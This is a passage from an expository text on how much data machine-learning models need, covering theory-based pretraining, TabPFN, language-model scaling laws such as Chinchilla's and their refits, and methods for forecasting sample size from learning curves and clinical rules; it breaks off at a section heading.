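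A learned symmetry can also remain inexact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tests how closely published force fields obey physical rules. On rotation, models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1, while three families that had to learn it scored close to zero. The test measures exactness, not average error, so a model can fail it and still predict forces well. Some models without built-in mirror symmetry had learned it and others had not, and training set size alone did not predict which.

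### Training on a theory's predictions first

Psychology has no exact symmetries of this kind, but it does have theories that are roughly right. Bourgin and colleagues used one to pretrain a network for choices between gambles, in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles similar to those in the CPC15 competition.
2. They used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble, and trained a network to reproduce these predictions.
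3. They fine-tuned the network on human choices, at a thousandth of the original learning rate so that it would not lose what it had learned from BEAST.

The pretrained network is called a cognitive model prior. On the small CPC15 dataset, the fine-tuned network had a mean squared error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST and 0.0739 for a network without pretraining. On the larger CPC18 dataset, its error was 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for BEAST-GB. Unlike BEAST-GB, the pretrained network needs only the description of the gambles as input, because its weights already contain an approximation of the theory.

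Bourgin and colleagues then varied the number of human choice problems, using up to about 10,400 from Choices13k. The table shows how much pretraining reduced the error on other problems.

| Training problems | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With 100 problems, pretraining cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With about 420, the pretrained network reached an error of 0.0138, slightly lower than that of a random forest trained on all 10,400. With the full dataset, pretraining made almost no difference to accuracy, though it still shortened training. Pretraining did not hurt accuracy because fine-tuning can depart from BEAST where the data justify it, as the trees in BEAST-GB do.

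### Training on a Bayesian model first

BEAST directly gives a prediction for any pair of gambles, but the predictions of many theories of learning are harder to compute. A Bayesian model of concept learning starts with a set of possible rules and a prior, which gives each rule a probability before any examples. Given some examples, the model predicts by averaging over every rule that fits them, and there may be too many such rules to list.

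In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) avoid the averaging. They draw a rule from the prior, use it to generate a few examples and a question, and train a network to give the rule's answer. By repeating this many times, they teach the network to approximate the Bayesian prediction. This step is called distillation. They then fine-tune the network on people's answers.

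One test was the number game, in which people see a few numbers that a hidden program has produced, such as 60, 80, 10 and 30, and judge whether it would also produce others. The Bayesian model has 5,084 rules, such as "multiples of 10" or "numbers from 50 to 60". Lake and colleagues distilled it into a neural network using 100,000 exercises, then fine-tuned the network on people's judgments about 178 sets of numbers. The table compares each model's predictions for 51 other sets with the proportion of people who said yes.

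| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network, distillation only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network, human data only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network, distillation then human data | 0.81 | 0.153 |

Distillation alone reproduced the Bayesian model, including its mistakes. Training on human data alone gave a smaller typical error than distillation but a lower correlation, probably because the network learned how often people say yes more easily than which numbers they say yes to. Combining the two worked best here and in the other three tests, which covered logical rules, simple categories and made-up instructions. The network trained only on human data had the worst overall fit in all four.

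Part of the improvement comes from making the theory more flexible. The number game is an unusual case in which researchers can adjust the Bayesian model directly. Fitting its prior to the human data hardly helped, leaving a typical error of 0.301. Also allowing unequal probabilities for the numbers within each rule gave the model 518,569 parameters and lowered the error to 0.166, close to the fine-tuned network's 0.153. The original model's assumption that a rule produces all its numbers equally often caused much more of the error than its prior did.

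The network has about 30 million weights, yet in the test with made-up instructions it was fine-tuned on data from only 166 people. Distillation makes this possible because the human data only has to correct a network that can already do the task. In the number game, for example, the Bayesian model explains 66 and 78 mainly as multiples of 6, whereas people and the fine-tuned network lean towards even numbers in general. Lake and colleagues note that distillation is unnecessary with a very large dataset of human behaviour, and cite the study that produced the mixture of theories as an example.

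### TabPFN and synthetic tables

TabPFN applies the same idea to tables of any kind. A program generates random rules linking the columns of a table and uses them to produce millions of synthetic tables. The network is given some rows of each table with their outcomes and other rows without, and learns to predict the missing outcomes. After this pretraining, it can predict unknown outcomes in a real table without changing its weights. If pretraining works well, its predictions approximate a Bayesian average over all the rules the program could have generated, weighted by how well they fit the table.

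The number of rows TabPFN can handle has grown quickly. The original version was for tables of up to 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a later version, states that TabPFN v2 raised the limit to 10,000 and was the first pretrained network of this kind to outperform tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. The current version takes up to a million rows, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

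The same report gives TabArena ratings for datasets of different sizes. The table below converts them into the expected share of comparisons each version wins against the highest-rated boosted trees, once those are tuned and averaged.

| Version | 500 to 10,000 rows | 10,000 to 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.6 | 76% | 63% |
| TabPFN-3 | 80% | 75% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 92% | 98% |

The older versions had a smaller advantage on larger tables, as one would expect if pretraining mainly makes up for missing data. TabPFN-3.5 wins more often on larger tables than on smaller ones, but not by a wider margin. TabArena also measures how much a model would gain from switching to the best model for each dataset. By this measure, TabPFN-3.5 leads boosted trees by about 9 percentage points in both size ranges, while TabPFN-3's lead falls from about 6 points to 3. The two ranges contain different datasets,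 so these figures don't measure how performance changes as a given dataset grows.

Other comparisons of TabPFN-3 with boosted trees show the same decline. On loan data, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) estimates that TabPFN-3's relative advantage over CatBoost, a popular boosting method, shrinks with every tenfold increase in rows, by 1.3 percentage points for predicting who will default and by nearly 18 points for predicting how much the lender will lose. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than the boosting method XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, though two of these leads were within the variation between runs. XGBoost was clearly ahead on records from two large intensive-care databases, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759.

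For the largest tables, training on the table itself still works best. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, some with more than 100,000 rows. Prior Labs reports that multilayer perceptrons, after tuning and averaging, still rank first on those large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap.

### How much other data is worth

Pretraining moves the need for data to another source, such as 303 million photographs, a simulator or a program that generates synthetic tables. How much that source helps depends on its size and how closely it matches the target.

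Suppose the transport agency can borrow m journeys from a neighbouring city to help fit its 2,000-parameter model. A model fitted only to the borrowed journeys would have an excess error of 2,000/m + Δ at home, where Δ comes from real differences between the cities. If these differences are spread evenly over the parameters in no consistent direction, and the agency weights the two sources in the best way, the borrowed journeys are worth

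2,000 ÷ (2,000/m + Δ)

local ones. With a million borrowed journeys and Δ = 0.05, this is about 38,000. Even an unlimited supply would be worth only 2,000/0.05, or 40,000.

Excess error would fall from 0.20 to 0.04 for an agency with 10,000 journeys of its own, but by only about 4 per cent for an agency with a million. In the experiments with BEAST, pretraining likewise helped greatly with 100 human choice problems and hardly at all with 10,400. A simulator can produce as many examples as needed, so its value is limited almost entirely by Δ, which here is the theory's misspecification. As with the mixture of theories, pretraining reduces the need for human data by less than it appears to, because psychologists also needed human data to develop BEAST.

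When the analyst has no data from the target, Δ adds directly to the error. For example, Bourgin and colleagues' network had an error of 0.0277 on online workers' choices when it was fine-tuned on laboratory choices. Fine-tuning on about 100 online problems instead was enough to reduce the error to 0.016. But two sources of data can also match closely. Lake and colleagues fine-tuned a network on one study of category learning and tested it on another from six years later, with different instructions and participants. The network achieved about 88 per cent of the improvement in fit that came from fine-tuning on the later study itself.

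Designers can sometimes reduce the mismatch when the pretraining data is synthetic. Earlier pretrained networks for tables did worse than conventional models when the rows to predict came from a new group, such as a hospital missing from the training rows. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted its program to generate more realistic tables of this kind. On real grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models. Prior Labs also enlarged the network and changed how it reads each cell, so the new synthetic tables may account for only part of the improvement.

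## Scaling laws as measurements of both errors in language models

Pretraining can spare an analyst from collecting more data, but pretraining itself requires data. A language model is pretrained on text, learning to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Its developers choose both the size of the network and the amount of text, so they can measure how the error depends on each. A single learning curve, such as the one for the network in the US travel survey, shows only how the error depends on the amount of data.

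Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in one formula, of a kind called a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. L is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

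### What the three terms measure

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the irreducible error that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters, so it corresponds to approximation error. The third term shrinks as the amount of text grows, as estimation error does.

The third term, the data term, matches estimation error only loosely because it also includes optimisation error. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute it to both a limited sample of text and a limited number of optimisation steps. Their networks read each token only once, so a run with less text also had less training.

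The optimisation part can be large. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network with 257 million parameters had a loss of 5.03 after one pass through 100 million tokens, and 3.42 after 16 passes through the same text with carefully tuned settings. The second run used no new text, so a shortage of text cannot explain the difference of 1.6. The optimisation share is probably smaller for networks trained on trillions of tokens, because one pass through 100 million tokens allows only about 380 weight updates.

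The Hoffmann law also differs from the theory in how it treats estimation error. In least squares, this error rises with the number of parameters, N. The law's data term doesn't contain N, so in the formula limited text raises the loss by the same amount for a network with 70 million parameters as for one with 70 billion. A network that sees each token once has little opportunity to memorise its sample, which may be why the formula worked without this dependence.

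### The terms for 70 billion parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163.

These figures suggest that limited data and training cost Chinchilla twice as much as limited size. But the constants are unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found two problems:

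- The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates Chinchilla's data term by about 15 per cent.
- The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped too early. The fit of the scaling law thus had an optimisation error of its own, as one of its lead authors confirmed.

The table applies each set of constants to Chinchilla.

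| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Re-estimated | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Re-estimating the scaling law hardly changes the predicted loss, but the data term falls to less than half its published value, and most of the difference is now attributed to the irreducible loss, E. The new estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, which is 40 per cent of the re-estimated data term. Chinchilla is also well outside the range of the fitted runs. The total loss is therefore much better known than the individual terms.

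*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the law to results for a different collection of web text, C4, with α and β constrained to be equal. Its constants give a similar answer, with Chinchilla's size term at 0.078 and its data term at 0.077.

The law also implies a best division of computing between size and text. Training takes roughly 6·N·D operations, so with a fixed budget a one per cent larger network has to read one per cent less text. This lowers the size term by α per cent and raises the data term by β per cent. The loss is lowest where

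α × (size term) = β × (data term)

With the re-estimated constants, both sides are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its 20 tokens per parameter are close to the optimum. With the published constants, the right side is 0.046, and the best ratio would be about 70 tokens per parameter. That contradicts the original paper's other two methods, which supported a ratio of about 20.

An earlier model, Gopher, used a similar amount of computing to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, its size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, for a total of 0.182, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. It had a quarter of the parameters, so its approximation error was presumably higher, but the additional training text more than made up for this.

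Hoffmann and colleagues also overstated their precision. They estimated that the best network size grows as a power of the computing used for training, with an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an interval more than forty times as wide, centred on about 0.50. As computing increases, network size and the amount of training text should still grow at about the same rate.

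### Reading the same text again

The Hoffmann law assumes that every token is new. When the supply of suitable text runs out, developers can train on the same text for several passes, or epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed that each repetition is worth less than the one before. If a network reads U unique tokens once and then R more times, the effective amount of data is

U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

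where R* is a fitted constant. This quantity replaces D in the law. With R* = 7.75, a value from later experiments, 100 million tokens count as about 350 million after four passes and 760 million after 16. They can never count as more than 875 million.

Effective data always rises with R, if only slightly, so the data term always falls. The formula therefore can't describe repetition that raises the loss, though it can describe repetition that has stopped helping. Muennighoff and colleagues also used an effective number of parameters, which levels off when a network is too large for its data. This number never falls as the network grows, so it can't make the loss rise either.

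In practice the loss does rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They first fitted the Hoffmann law to runs with a single pass. They then used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and attributed the remaining loss to repetition. The simplest version of their law is

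L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Repeated tokens still reduce the data term, but they also add a penalty proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. Like estimation error, this penalty rises with capacity and falls with sample size. The law adds only one constant, P, yet it accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in loss among runs with repetition, compared with 58 per cent for effective data. It also did better on Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, which went up to 64 passes.

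A more flexible version lets the penalty grow at other rates. Doubling the number of extra passes then roughly triples the penalty, and doubling the network's size multiplies it by about 2.5. The table uses the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted for this version to predict the loss of a network with 250 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Passes | Effective data | Overfitting penalty | Penalty, strong weight decay |
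|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| 8 | 3.40 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 16 | 3.29 | 3.95 | 3.51 |

The two laws agree for up to four passes and then diverge. By 16 passes, overfitting has cancelled most of the benefit of the extra training. Lovelace and colleagues scored each network at the end of its run, so a developer who stopped training at the best point would avoid some of this harm.

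### What weight decay costs and saves

For the last column of the table, Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 and kept the other settings the same. In the simplest version of the law, P fell from 0.0231 to 0.0071, a drop of about 70 per cent. Switching to a more heavily filtered collection of text changed P by only 5 per cent, so the penalty depends much more on regularisation than on which of these two collections the network is trained on.

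When text is plentiful, strong weight decay increases the loss. The fitted E rose from 1.84 to 2.05, and to 2.79 when weight decay was set to 3.0. The entropy of the text cannot depend on weight decay, so E must include some error caused by training as well as the irreducible error. Regularisation here lowers one error but raises another, so it reduces the loss only when text is scarce enough.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the configurations their law recommended for 250 million unique tokens. The table gives the perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

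| Training operations | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 10^19 | 23.1 | 20.3 |

With standard weight decay, tripling the computing achieved almost nothing. With strong weight decay, the same increase kept lowering the perplexity.

The choice of law also affects how to divide computation between network size and passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the Hoffmann law predicts that 700 million parameters and ten passes are best, a combination that gave a perplexity of 20.4. The law with the overfitting penalty predicts that 2.2 billion parameters and three passes are best, which gave 17.7. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller networks and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Hoffmann law, which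 came from other researchers' runs and explained only 71 per cent of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-pass results. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those results, they explained 99 per cent of the variation and the recommendation reversed.

### Limited text costs larger networks more

Developers with ample computing power can also retune everything for each network. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026), Kim and colleagues fixed the amount of text and looked for the lowest loss achievable with unlimited computing power. According to Xu and colleagues, the study found that simply adding passes over the text and parameters can lead to overfitting, and that much stronger weight decay than usual lowers the best attainable loss.

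Xu and colleagues followed the same approach with five network sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay for each of the 20 combinations. Networks with more parameters per token needed more regularisation. With 100 million tokens, the best weight decay rose from 0.4 for the smallest network to 3.2 for the largest. With 400 million, it rose from 0.1 to 0.8.

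These results contradict the additive form of the Hoffmann law. If U_1 and U_2 are two amounts of text, the law predicts that moving from one to the other changes the loss by

B/U_1^β − B/U_2^β

for a network of any size. Fitted to the 20 results, it predicts that 400 million tokens should give a loss 0.35 lower than 100 million. The actual difference was about 0.27 for the smallest network and 0.43 for the largest. A small network runs out of capacity before it can use all the extra text, while a large one can learn more from it.

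Xu and colleagues propose a law called SoftQ, in which size and data interact:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The excess loss falls as N^(−α) if text is unlimited, and as U^(−α/(1+α)) if the network is unlimited. The constant ρ controls how sharply one limit changes to the other. SoftQ assumes, much as Zhao and Ren do, that a network learns common skills before rare ones. It has five constants, like the Hoffmann law, but predicts better. When Xu and colleagues fitted both laws without the 400-million-token runs, SoftQ's typical error on those runs was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Hoffmann law. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better, with a typical error of 0.008 compared with the Hoffmann law's 0.040.

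However, a law can fit the results well even if its E does not measure irreducible error. When fitted to the same 20 results, the Hoffmann law has an E of 2.11 and SoftQ has an E of 0.31. Without the runs on 400 million tokens, SoftQ's E is practically zero. All the losses in the experiment are about 2.9 or higher, so it is hard to tell from them where the curves would level off.

Tuning also affects comparisons between kinds of model. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, did better than ordinary ones on limited text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with standard weight decay in networks of 257 million parameters, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage had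 come from weak regularisation of the ordinary models.

### Separating too little training from too little text

Neither SoftQ nor the Hoffmann law has separate terms for optimisation error and estimation error. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate them by counting the examples a network sees, T, apart from the unique examples, D. They add up three difficulties:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

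The first term is for too little capacity, the second for too little training and the third for overfitting. They correspond roughly to approximation, optimisation and estimation error. The loss is then

L = E + (L_0 − E)·h/(1 + h)

where L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, L_0 is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or 10.4. The Hoffmann law has no such ceiling, and its predicted loss becomes infinite as the data shrink to nothing.

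Bryant and Liu compared this law with five others on nine sets of results from areas including images, physical simulations and language. They held out either the runs with the most computing or those with the most data. Their law had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) also includes a term for overfitting, in a more general formula that can cover settings such as the learning rate.

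With unlimited training, the second difficulty disappears. The best network size is then the one at which

α·a/N^α = γ·c·N^γ/D^δ

Beyond this size, the overfitting term grows faster than the capacity term shrinks, so a larger network does worse however long it trains. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters. The law is smooth and leaves out double descent. Its constants apply only to a fixed training method, so the best size could change if the developer adjusted the regularisation for each network.

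### Using capacity when the text cannot grow

Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does change. They trained networks on 100 million tokens, with weight decay tuned for each network size, and the loss fell steadily from 3.62 with 72 million parameters to 3.34 with 1.4 billion. The largest network had the lowest loss even though it had 14 parameters for every unique token, nearly 300 times Chinchilla's ratio. Strong regularisation allowed it to benefit from its size on a sample that would otherwise have been far too small.

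But the gains from adding parameters were shrinking. Going from 664 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by only 0.03. According to the fitted SoftQ law, doubling the training text for the largest network would lower the loss by 0.23.

Better regularisation can help a network learn somewhat more from the same text. In addition to ordinary training, Xu and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next token with some earlier tokens hidden at random. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 for the smallest network and 0.03 for the two largest. For 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that it had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much unique text.

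SoftQ also gives the loss of an infinitely large network, which would have no approximation error that more parameters could remove. That loss is 3.30 with 100 million tokens, while a network with 1.4 billion parameters and 200 million tokens would reach 3.10. At this scale, a second 100 million tokens would therefore lower the loss more than any number of additional parameters. These experiments stop at 400 million tokens, a tiny fraction of Chinchilla's training data, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

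## Planning how much data to collect

Fitting a scaling law takes dozens or hundreds of training runs. A hospital or transport agency can do something similar on a smaller scale by measuring how error falls as models train on larger portions of a pilot sample. It can then extrapolate the curve to estimate whether more data would let a flexible model achieve lower error than a hand-specified one.

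### From a pilot sample to a forecast

1. Set aside a test set. Keep all the records of one household, patient or hospital on the same side of the split to prevent leakage.
2. Put the remaining records in random order and take nested subsets, such as the first 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Repeat this with other random orders.
3. Tune and train both models from scratch on every subset.
4. Plot the average error of each model against sample size, along with the spread between repeats.
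5. Fit a floor plus a power law, c + a/n^b, to each curve.
6. Find the sample size at which the fitted curves cross, and calculate the gap between them at larger sizes.

Viering and Loog recommend tuning the model at every sample size n because the best settings can depend strongly on n. Yan and colleagues add that any preprocessing, such as filling in missing values, should use only the records in the subset, since an analyst planning data collection doesn't yet have the rest. In their experiments, standardising the inputs removed most of the irregularities in the multilayer perceptron's curves.

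The spread between repeats is misleadingly small near the full size of the pilot. Only one subset contains all 2,000 records, and subsets almost as large overlap heavily, so their errors vary less than they would across fresh samples. These sizes matter most for extrapolation.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the transport agency wants to predict whether a journey will arrive late, and error is the share of wrong predictions. It has 2,000 pilot journeys for training. The hand-specified model's error has levelled off at 0.125. The flexible model's error follows 0.10 + 2/√n, where n is the number of training journeys. This gives 0.226 at 250 journeys and 0.145 at 2,000, so the flexible model has the higher error at every sample size the agency can test.

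The curves cross where 2/√n = 0.025, at 6,400 journeys. After that, the flexible model's lead grows slowly and is only 0.005 at 10,000 journeys. Reducing its error to 0.11 requires 2/√n = 0.01, or 40,000 journeys, and no amount of data would bring the error below 0.10.

The forecast for 0.11 depends heavily on the floor. Raising the floor from 0.10 to 0.105 halves the distance between the floor and the target, which quadruples the requirement to 160,000 journeys if nothing else changes. But refitting the curve with a different floor also changes a and b, which makes the increase smaller. The table shows curves refitted to give the same errors at 250 and 2,000 journeys.

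| Fitted floor | Curves cross at | Error reaches 0.11 at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 5,900 | 26,000 |
| 0.100 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.105 | 7,200 | 94,000 |

Between 250 and 2,000 journeys, the first and last curves stay within 0.001 of the middle one. An error rate of about 0.15 measured on 2,000 test journeys has a standard error of 0.008. Scoring every model on the same journeys removes some of this noise from the shape of the curve, but the pilot is still too noisy to distinguish the three floors. The estimate of the crossing is much more certain than the estimate of how much data is needed to reach an error rate of 0.11, because the crossing is closer to the pilot data and further above the floor.

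### How well extrapolation works

It is easier to predict the error at a given sample size than the sample size needed for a given error. If a forecast of the error is wrong by a small amount δ, the estimated sample size is wrong by a proportion of roughly

δ ÷ (b × (target error − floor))

With b = 0.5, a mistake of 0.001 changes the agency's estimate by 8 per cent at the crossing and by 20 per cent at an error of 0.11.

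Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues tested the easier task in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* (2012). They fitted 568 power laws to learning curves for classifying waveforms and patient-record sentences about smoking, giving more weight to larger samples. The average forecast error fell below one percentage point once they had 80 to 560 labelled examples, depending on the dataset and how they chose the examples. The confidence intervals widened as the forecasts went further beyond the data, and one fit had a typical error of 11 points. Their classifier was linear, so its curves probably flattened sooner than a deep network's would.

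A small error in predicted accuracy can mean a large error in the estimated amount of data needed. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) studied a network that needed about 900,000 ImageNet photographs to reach 67 per cent accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to its results on up to 600,000 photographs. The curves' predictions of its accuracy at 900,000 were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of photographs needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

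The curve that best predicts accuracy can give the worst estimate of how much data to collect. When Mahmood and colleagues predicted accuracy using only a tenth of ImageNet, an arctangent curve had a typical error of 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. But someone relying on the arctangent curve to reach 67 per cent accuracy would have collected about 4.5 million photographs, five times as many as needed. The power law underestimated the amount needed, for some targets by more than half.

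Collecting in several rounds and refitting the curve after each one corrects much of this. Using five rounds instead of one raised the power law's worst result on ImageNet from 43 to 85 per cent of the data needed. Mahmood and colleagues raised it to 107 per cent by also aiming for a slightly higher accuracy than they needed, with a margin tuned on another dataset. Without the extra rounds, such a margin can lead a team to collect far more data than it needs. On one driving task, a single round with the margin collected at least 24 times as much as needed. These were simulations with a fixed network, and a team that improves its network between rounds will also change the curve.

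A power law does not always fit a learning curve best. Viering and Loog describe a study in which simple formulas fitted the learning curves of 86 datasets well. An exponential, which approaches its floor much faster, fitted best for 64 of them, and a power law with a floor fitted best for 13. Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, found that accuracy on six motion-sensor datasets grew with the logarithm of the sample size. But a logarithm adds the same accuracy each time the sample size doubles and eventually exceeds 100 per cent, so an analyst can't use it to predict where a model will level off.

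It is therefore safer to fit several formulas and treat the range of answers as the forecast. When Mahmood and colleagues did this with eight formulas for image classification, the range contained the true data requirement more than 80 per cent of the time. No smooth formula will predict the sudden improvements that Yan and colleagues found in some perceptron learning curves. The squared error of the fits was typically more than ten times as large on curves that do not fall steadily as on curves that do.

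The most optimistic recent result comes from chest X-rays. In *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 21 conditions by keeping pretrained image networks fixed and training only a final linear layer, which leaves few parameters to estimate. They conclude that about 50 positive cases, with five negative cases for each, are enough to forecast the AUC at which a classifier will level off.

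Their forecasts of how many cases a classifier needs look much less reliable. The fitting program only allowed final AUCs between 0.8 and 1.0, so it could not fit a curve that levels off below 0.8. For collarbone fractures, one network had an AUC of 0.73 with all the available cases, and the fitted curve implied that it would need more than a million to reach 0.90. For collapsed lung tissue, the same network was forecast to reach 0.90 with 67 cases, but its AUC with all the available cases was 0.81, so that forecast was probably far too low.

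### Rules of thumb and simulation

Without a pilot sample, an analyst has to start from a rule of thumb or a simulation. For logit models, *Sample Size Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a university note, gives an absolute minimum of ten events per variable for the least common alternative. For choices between two alternatives, it also cites later advice to use 50 events per variable and at least 500 observations. With ten variables and an alternative that people choose 5 per cent of the time, the first rule requires 2,000 observations and the second requires 10,000.

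In *Is your dataset big enough?*, Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2018) derived the rule of 50 observations per weight for neural networks from synthetic and real choice data. An older rule requires ten observations per feature or parameter. Kruzel and Klein consider this older rule inadequate for deep networks, and found that the performance of their own networks often levelled off with far fewer samples than such rules suggest.

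Networks with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of data, although rules like these assume that estimation error depends mainly on that number. In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, Silvey and Liu (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units on growing samples from 16 clinical datasets. They recorded the sample size at which its AUC came within 0.02 of its value on the full dataset. The Heart and Cholesterol datasets have 13 predictors each, so the network had about 320 weights for both. It needed 1,824 records for Heart and 180,835 for Cholesterol, while the rule of 50 records per weight gives about 16,000 for each.

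The two datasets differ in how common the outcome is, how predictable it is and how far its relationship with the predictors departs from a simple logistic form. Across all 16 datasets, Silvey and Liu could explain most of the variation in required sample size with traits like these. But they chose up to three of six traits for each method, and a good fit is easy to achieve with only 16 datasets.

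The median requirement was 696 records for logistic regression and 12,298 for the network. Each method's target was its own final performance, so these figures are not the sample sizes at which the network overtakes logistic regression. On Cholesterol, logistic regression never exceeded about 0.669, so the network must have overtaken it well before reaching its own target of 0.694 at 180,835 records. The crossover near 10,000 trips in the US travel survey came from one pair of models on one dataset, so it is also unsafe to use as a general rule.

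Phan-Trong, Gupta and Venkatesh (2026), in *A Statistical Approach to Estimate Sample Size of Machine Learning Models*, base the sample size on the shape of the fitted function rather than the number of weights. They train a model on pilot data and approximate it with a ReLU network, which divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. They then find the smallest sample that would let a standard test detect the local relationship in most of that space. A more complicated function needs more data, but the calculation can't account for a bend in the function if the pilot sample is too small to reveal it.

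Medical researchers often use criteria developed by Riley and colleagues. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, describe three conditions that the sample must satisfy:

- The correction for overfitting should shrink the coefficients by less than 10 per cent.
- The model should fit new patients almost as well as the training sample.
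- The estimate of the average risk should be precise.

The formulas are quick to use, but they cover only regression models and assume that the model has the right form.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues built a simulation package, pmsims, that can handle other models. The analyst specifies the predictors, the model, a measure of performance, the performance expected from a very large sample and an acceptable shortfall from it. The program adjusts an artificial population to match these specifications, draws training samples of different sizes from it, and tests the fitted models on new cases. It returns the smallest size at which 80 per cent of the fitted models meet the target, a criterion called assurance. Many other methods require only that models meet the target on average, so a hospital that trains its model once may have a substantial chance of missing it.

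Methods for calculating sample size give widely different answers. In one case study, 6.3 per cent of patients had the outcome and there were ten predictors. The rule of ten events per variable gives about 1,600 patients, while the full set of methods gave between 200 and 6,000 for logistic regression. Even with the same criterion, the simulation package pmsims gave 3,510 and another simulation package gave 940. Across the three case studies, machine-learning models needed on average five to ten times as much data as logistic regression.

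A simulation also can't show whether a hand-specified model is misspecified for the real data. If the analyst generates the outcomes from a logistic model, a flexible model will never outperform logistic regression at any sample size. If the generating model is more complicated, the flexible model can start to outperform logistic regression at almost any sample size. Simulation is therefore more useful for choosing the size of a pilot than for predicting how the models will perform with more data than the pilot provides.

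### Choosing what to buy

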